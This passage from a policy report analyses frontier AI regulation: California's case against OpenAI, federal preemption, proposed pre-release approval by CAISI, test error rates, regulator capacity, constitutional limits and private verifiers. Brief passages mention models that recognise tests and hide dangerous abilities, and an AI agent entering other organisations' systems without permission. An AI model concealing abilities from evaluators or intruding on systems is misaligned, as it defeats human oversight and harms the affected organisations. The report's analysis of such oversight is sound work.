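A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, which could make the total much larger. California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations.

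The court orders that Bonta seeks could matter more than the money, because a judge could directly affect development by requiring OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors experimental models. SB 53 gives officials no such power. However, litigation may take years, the allegations are still unproven, and an order would bind only OpenAI. The company had started to tighten its test environments and internet access before the suit, so safer tests next year would be weak evidence that the suit caused the improvement.

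### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Congress can override state law with a federal statute. The president can't do this by executive order alone, and a federal agency needs authority from Congress. In July 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws. That September the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, opened an inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

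A White House order in December 2025 tried to discourage state AI laws by calling for the Justice Department to challenge them in court and for cuts in federal broadband money to states that kept them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway. A state that depends on that money might decide differently, so the order could have more influence on states that have not yet legislated than on New York or California.

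The most detailed attempt in Congress is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the 269-page text as a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before the two introduced a bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports.

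Supporters of a single federal standard can point to the number of state proposals. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills that states have introduced and 150 that they have enacted. A small company with customers in every state could struggle to follow them all. This argument is weaker against the three frontier laws, which apply to few companies and largely repeat one another. The Center says these laws appear coordinated. A large developer could write one framework for all three states, use New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and hire an auditor for Illinois.

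SB 53 also includes a mechanism that avoids duplicate incident reports without overriding state law. California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state requirement. If the developer does not follow it, California can treat that as a violation of state law.

Critics worry that Congress would trade existing protections for weaker ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If a three-year ban on state laws began in early 2027, it could also suspend Illinois's audits for their first two years, before anyone had learned whether they worked.

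By October, Obernolte and Trahan were backing the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's version much weaker and fears it would prevent stronger regulation later. A federal law that imposed few duties could leave companies with less oversight than they have now, especially if it permanently overrode state rules. But a strong one would also protect people in the many states that have no frontier law.

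The exact wording of any override would determine what happens to cases like California's. The June draft's ban targets laws about AI development, so it would probably suspend much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business, so a state could argue that they do not target AI. OpenAI could reply that a court order changing how it tests models regulates AI development in practice, even if the order is based on a general law. Congress could settle the question in advance by stating whether the override covers general laws when a state uses them against an AI developer.

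## How would a system of approval before release work?

No law in force in California or the EU requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the New York and Illinois laws will not either. China's filing process comes close to requiring it, as did the US government's handling of GPT-5.6 in June. A system of approval before release would make permission a general legal requirement, ideally with a published standard and a deadline for the decision.

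### Where the idea came from

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The maker of a certified system would be liable only for negligence. Scherer intended this difference in liability to encourage companies to seek certification.

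Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they were. For many, disclosure would be enough, but the agency could keep the riskiest off the market until their makers had shown in trials that the algorithms were safe and effective. Such trials would be easier to run on a self-driving car than on a general-purpose model.

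The large developers took up the idea in 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Washington then turned against regulation until the events of 2026 revived the debate. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a precedent for binding standards but not for approval, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the government checks afterwards.

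### One application from start to finish

Suppose Congress put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in charge of approving releases, and the company in California wanted to release Heron. The time limits below are invented, but most of the steps resemble steps in drug approval or in a 2026 proposal.

The company would give notice before training began, so that CAISI could assign staff and agree on tests early. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, which draws on a meeting of experts on medicines and AI, FDA staff and drug manufacturers agree in advance on end points, the outcomes that determine whether a trial has succeeded. If the real outcome would take too long to observe, they can use a substitute, such as tumour shrinkage instead of remission. CAISI would need substitutes too, because nobody can run a trial of a biological attack. For example, CAISI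 could measure whether novices plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure better with Heron than with a search engine.

Testers would then need access to two versions of Heron: one with safeguards, to check whether they hold, and one without, to find out what a user could do if they failed. Testers should also connect Heron to the software tools that customers will use. If CAISI had only 30 days with the finished model, it would have to leave out slow experiments, but evaluators already working inside the company could start during training.

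CAISI must then decide which test scores are good enough. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular illness, but Heron has thousands of uses and no official could add up their benefits. CAISI could instead ask whether Heron, with its safeguards on, gives materially more help with a serious attack than the tools people already have. Anthropic defended Fable with roughly this argument. But if a purely comparative standard lets each model raise a novice's chance of success by up to 5 percentage points, six approvals could raise it by 30 points without any model failing. The standard would therefore also need a fixed ceiling.

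CAISI could also approve Heron with conditions. Sexton recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access. CAISI might allow the company to sell access through its own servers but forbid it from publishing the weights, because nobody could recall them once they were published.

If CAISI refused, the company would need written reasons and a quick way to appeal. A year-long court case is little use for a model that will be outdated in six months, so the law might give an appeal panel 15 days to decide and a court another 30. Since 2007, the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. A similar duty for AI would let outsiders check whether officials treated companies alike, though officials would need to remove details that could help an attacker.

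Approval relies on a prediction of how a model will behave, so CAISI would continue to monitor Heron after release. The company would report incidents and apply again after a major change. Developers update their models so often that requiring a new application for every update would overwhelm CAISI. The law could instead define a major change by a cut-off, such as a stated amount of extra training or a large rise in a test score.

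The last step is withdrawal. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In its blueprint *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for a fair and clearly defined procedure whenever officials pause or prohibit a model. For Heron, this could mean a written finding and several days to repair the fault, far more time than Anthropic had in June. Immediate suspension would be allowed only if serious harm was imminent.

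### What do the proposals of late 2026 require?

According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main bills in Congress would each let the government block dangerous models and would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department in charge of evaluations. None would override stronger state laws. That is a large change since the summer, when the draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

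The bills differ on who does the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before both internal use and release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government authorises to check whether a developer meets set safety goals. Three months before he introduced MONITOR, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued for independent monitors within the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

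Only MONITOR would make every advanced model wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also revive part of Scherer's approach by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

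FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version in July with colleagues from both parties. Under that version, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that nobody would have to decide before each release whether the model should go ahead. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public because no one had reported the risk.

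California's bills of 7 December are not approval systems either. Under AB 1, a developer would assess its own frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

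SB 27 would regulate the pace of AI development more than individual products. It would make developers wait before using a new model for their own research, and it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research. The bill doesn't yet give a percentage. Suppose the cap is 50% and a company uses 80 of its 100 units of computing power for research. It would have to cut that to 50. If it then doubled its computing power to 200 units, it could use 100 for research, more than the 80 it used before the cap. The cap would therefore slow a company that can't quickly buy more chips much more than one that can. State officials could also limit the deployment of frontier models, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

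In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Lifland and colleagues note that SB 27's research delay follows the same idea as his suggested wait of 60 to 90 days.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The proposal resembles approval before release, but it applies to a level of ability rather than a product, so it would cover a model that never left the laboratory. Their suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, has the weaknesses that Kaplan identified. The plan would also need someone other than the developer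 to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

| Proposal | Who would check | What officials could stop | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models and overly fast development | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model without approval | The approval rule concerns release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | Yes, in the July version |
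| California's AB 1 | The developer, with state-assigned evaluators | Activities that contribute to a serious incident | Yes |
| California's SB 27 | Independent verifiers of monthly reports | Research above the cap, and some deployment | Yes |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Open | Progress past an agreed limit without safeguards | Yes |

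Starting dates could matter as much as legal powers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would wait 18 months. If the recent trend continues, AI agents' time horizons would grow about 32-fold in that time. SB 27's two main limits would start on 1 April 2027. However, Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, point out that nobody independent would have to verify companies' figures until October 2028, and the state would have no power to audit them during those 18 months.

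### How often would the tests be wrong?

Any test will miss some dangerous models and hold back some safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 100 models and 5 of them are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

Dangerous models held: 5 × 0.8 = 4

Safe models held: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

Share of held models that are dangerous: 4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30%

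About 70% of the models that officials hold back are therefore safe, even though the test is right about nine times out of ten. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Developers would have many honest complaints about delays, and critics could cite them as proof that the system had failed. But the test would also do a great deal of good by cutting the share of released models that are dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%, or 1 of the 86 or 87 released.

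Officials can make the test easier or harder to pass, and the errors shift accordingly.

| Test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held | Share of held models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 60%, wrongly flags 2% | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |

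Moving from the looser test to the original one stops one more dangerous model and delays 7.6 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 7.6 times as much harm to society as delaying a safe one. Moving to the stricter test stops another 0.75 dangerous models and delays 19 more safe ones, so releasing a dangerous model would have to do more than 25 times as much harm. The risk from a model that could help cause a pandemic would easily justify the stricter test, but the risk from one that makes ordinary fraud slightly easier might not justify even the original.

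The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the model is held. Officials could give every held model a second test and release those that pass. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about one safe model would still be on hold. But another 0.8 dangerous models would be released, bringing the total to 1.8. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because an ability that stays hidden in one test may stay hidden in the next.

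Hidden abilities would damage the system most. If models that can recognise a test cut its catch rate from 80% to 40%, three of the five dangerous models reach the public, and the developers of 9.5 safe models still have to wait. Only better tests can reduce both kinds of error at once, and they require skilled people, computing power and access.

### Could a public office keep up?

CAISI has an annual appropriation of $15 million. The Great American AI Act would have raised that to $100 million and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024, though it also oversees food, medical devices and much else.

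If developers submitted 30 models a year for approval and CAISI did nothing else, it would have $500,000 for each model, or $3.3 million with the larger budget. If each review took one team 30 days, two teams could finish about 24 a year. The queue would then grow by about six models every year, and developers would end up waiting much longer than a month. Three teams could finish about 36 a year and keep up.

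A requirement for approval before release would mean little if an understaffed office cut its tests short to avoid a queue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint OpenAI published in June, argues that a requirement to pass CAISI's review binds only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. But it also argues that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

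Another option is to separate testing from enforcement. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that CAISI has no regulatory authority today, and suggests that CAISI develop shared test methods while other officials issue licences and enforce rules. Companies might then cooperate more openly with CAISI's researchers. But the licensing office would still need enough expertise to understand the test results and defend its decisions in court.

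These costs are all small compared with the industry's spending. A $100 million budget for CAISI would equal about 0.15% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on track for as of August. Companies could pay through fees, as drug companies have since 1992, but an office that depends on fees may start to treat the companies as customers. Recruiting the specialists would be harder than finding the money.

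### Free speech and due process

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that bars people from publishing something until an official approves it. Courts have not settled how far this protects AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing a licence to publish encryption code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the judges could decide. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

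A developer that wants to publish weights would probably have the strongest claim, because publication is the act that needs permission. However, almost nobody can read a model's weights, whereas people read source code to learn from it. A company that sells access to a model looks more like an ordinary service business.

If a court treated an approval rule as a licence to speak, the regulator would have to meet the standards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court allowed states to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and bore the burden of proof. Putting that burden on an AI regulator would remove what *Lessons from the FDA for AI* counts as a main advantage of drug-style review, that the manufacturer has to prove safety. Congress could reduce the risk of such a ruling by limiting the tests to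 dangerous abilities, such as attacking a power grid, and leaving out political bias and offensive opinions. An American court would be very unlikely to uphold content tests like China's.

Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away property or liberty, is easier to satisfy. Courts weigh what the company could lose, how likely a mistake is and what the government needs to protect. In a real emergency, officials can usually act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise both an emergency power and due process, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The test-error example is a good reason to take the promise of due process seriously, because if most held models are safe, a developer whose model is held often has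 a strong case against the hold.

Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what such laws mean. A statute that told CAISI only to block "unsafe" models would invite years of litigation. Congress would have to state the standard more precisely, or say plainly that it was leaving the details to the agency.

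### Political misuse

An official who can refuse to approve a model can use that power to punish a company. Sexton thinks giving this power to the executive branch could lead to more interference like the Fable order. Drug approval has had similar problems. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to make emergency contraception more widely available.

Congress once protected some regulators by barring the president from dismissing their commissioners without cause. The Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes that protection much less reliable. The main bills also give important powers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss for any reason.

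Supporters of approval reply that political control already exists. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified, and Sexton calls a standing government veto the status quo. A statute could replace that with published tests, deadlines and written reasons, so a company treated worse than a competitor could show a judge the difference. This argument is persuasive as long as the statute also limits the informal methods. Otherwise, Commerce could approve Heron under the new law and take it offline with an export letter the next day, and the company would have to deal with both processes.

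A statute would also give a hostile administration a stronger legal basis than it had in June. One safeguard would be to have career staff make and publish the technical finding. The Secretary could still overrule it, but would have to explain why publicly.

### Rules that age

An approval standard written for this year's models may be irrelevant to next year's. The SAFE AI Act and SB 27 deal with this by letting officials adjust the limits. California's emergency office would revise SB 27's caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). At the recent rate of progress, models' time horizons would still grow by about 75% between revisions, but a legislature would rarely revise the caps even once a year.

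Frequent changes to the cap would disrupt companies' work, because a training run can take months and the cap might be lowered halfway through. Companies building nuclear plants had this problem when regulators introduced new safety rules during construction. A regulator could apply each new cap only to training runs that start after it takes effect, but developers would then have a reason to start runs early and keep training the same model for as long as possible.

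Delegation also requires trust in whoever sets the numbers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, though he says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI may soon automate its own research. Someone who doubts that forecast has good reason to share his earlier view.

### Would private verifiers work better?

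Independent verification organisations are meant to solve several of these problems. Each developer hires one of several authorised verifiers, which can pay market salaries and update their methods without a new regulation. Supporters also hope the verifiers will be harder for a White House to control.

The weakness of relying on verifiers is that developers pay them. The market has only five large customers, so a verifier that works for two of them could lose half its income by failing one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high grades to many bad mortgage securities while the issuers paid their fees. The same could happen with AI verifiers even if they are honest, because developers would learn which one was easiest to satisfy.

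AB 1 suggests a remedy, since it would have the state assign evaluators, so a company couldn't reward a lenient verifier by choosing it. Officials could also rotate assignments and occasionally repeat a verifier's tests. These measures would bring back some of the public cost and political influence that private verification was supposed to avoid, but checking one model in five takes far fewer staff than checking them all.

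Private verifiers may also be slow to appear, since ARI notes that no private market for this work exists yet. ARI proposes that the government do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved firms, while keeping the power to act itself. This order seems sensible because officials who have done the tests will be better at judging the verifiers. Some evidence about biological weapons or foreign hackers will also be classified, and government staff can see it more easily.

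US law may determine whether the government or a private verifier makes the final decision on a release. Courts generally let private bodies help a public agency as long as the agency keeps control. A private verifier that could veto a release on its own would therefore be open to legal challenge, more so than one that advised the Commerce Secretary. In an advisory role, verifiers would provide the government with expertise more than they would protect against its interference.

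California may provide the first evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. A useful early check would be to give two verifiers the same model and see how often they disagree.

### Expiry dates and preset triggers

Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider mistakes, but its effect depends on what happens when the time runs out. Suppose CAISI has 60 days to review Heron. If the law then clears Heron automatically, as US law did with new drugs from 1938 to 1962, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through. The same office will block safe models if Heron has to stay off the market. A compromise would clear ordinary models automatically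 but require explicit approval for any that had failed an agreed test.

The law itself could also expire after four years unless Congress voted to renew it, based on the record of held models, errors and delays. Companies would then be less likely to face an outdated system indefinitely. But they might invest less in compliance while they waited for the deadline, and a divided Congress could let a useful law lapse because it couldn't agree on whether to renew it.

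A preset trigger delays a duty until it is needed. For example, approval could become compulsory once any model passes a stated test of biological skill. This appeals to people who doubt that strict control is necessary yet, because the duty never takes effect if the danger never arrives. Developers could still game a known test, as Leicht objects, but using several tests and keeping some secret would make that harder.

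Events are harder to manipulate than test scores. A law could require approval after an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, whatever its test results. This kind of trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it suits harms that start small. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been early enough to serve as a trigger, but a pandemic would be too late.

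A trigger could also depend on whether the regulator is ready. Congress could make approval compulsory only after an outside review finds that CAISI can decide 90% of cases within 60 days. This would protect companies from a requirement that nobody could administer, but opponents in Congress could block the requirement indefinitely by withholding CAISI's funding. A deadline for starting would prevent that, but the requirement might then take effect before CAISI is ready.
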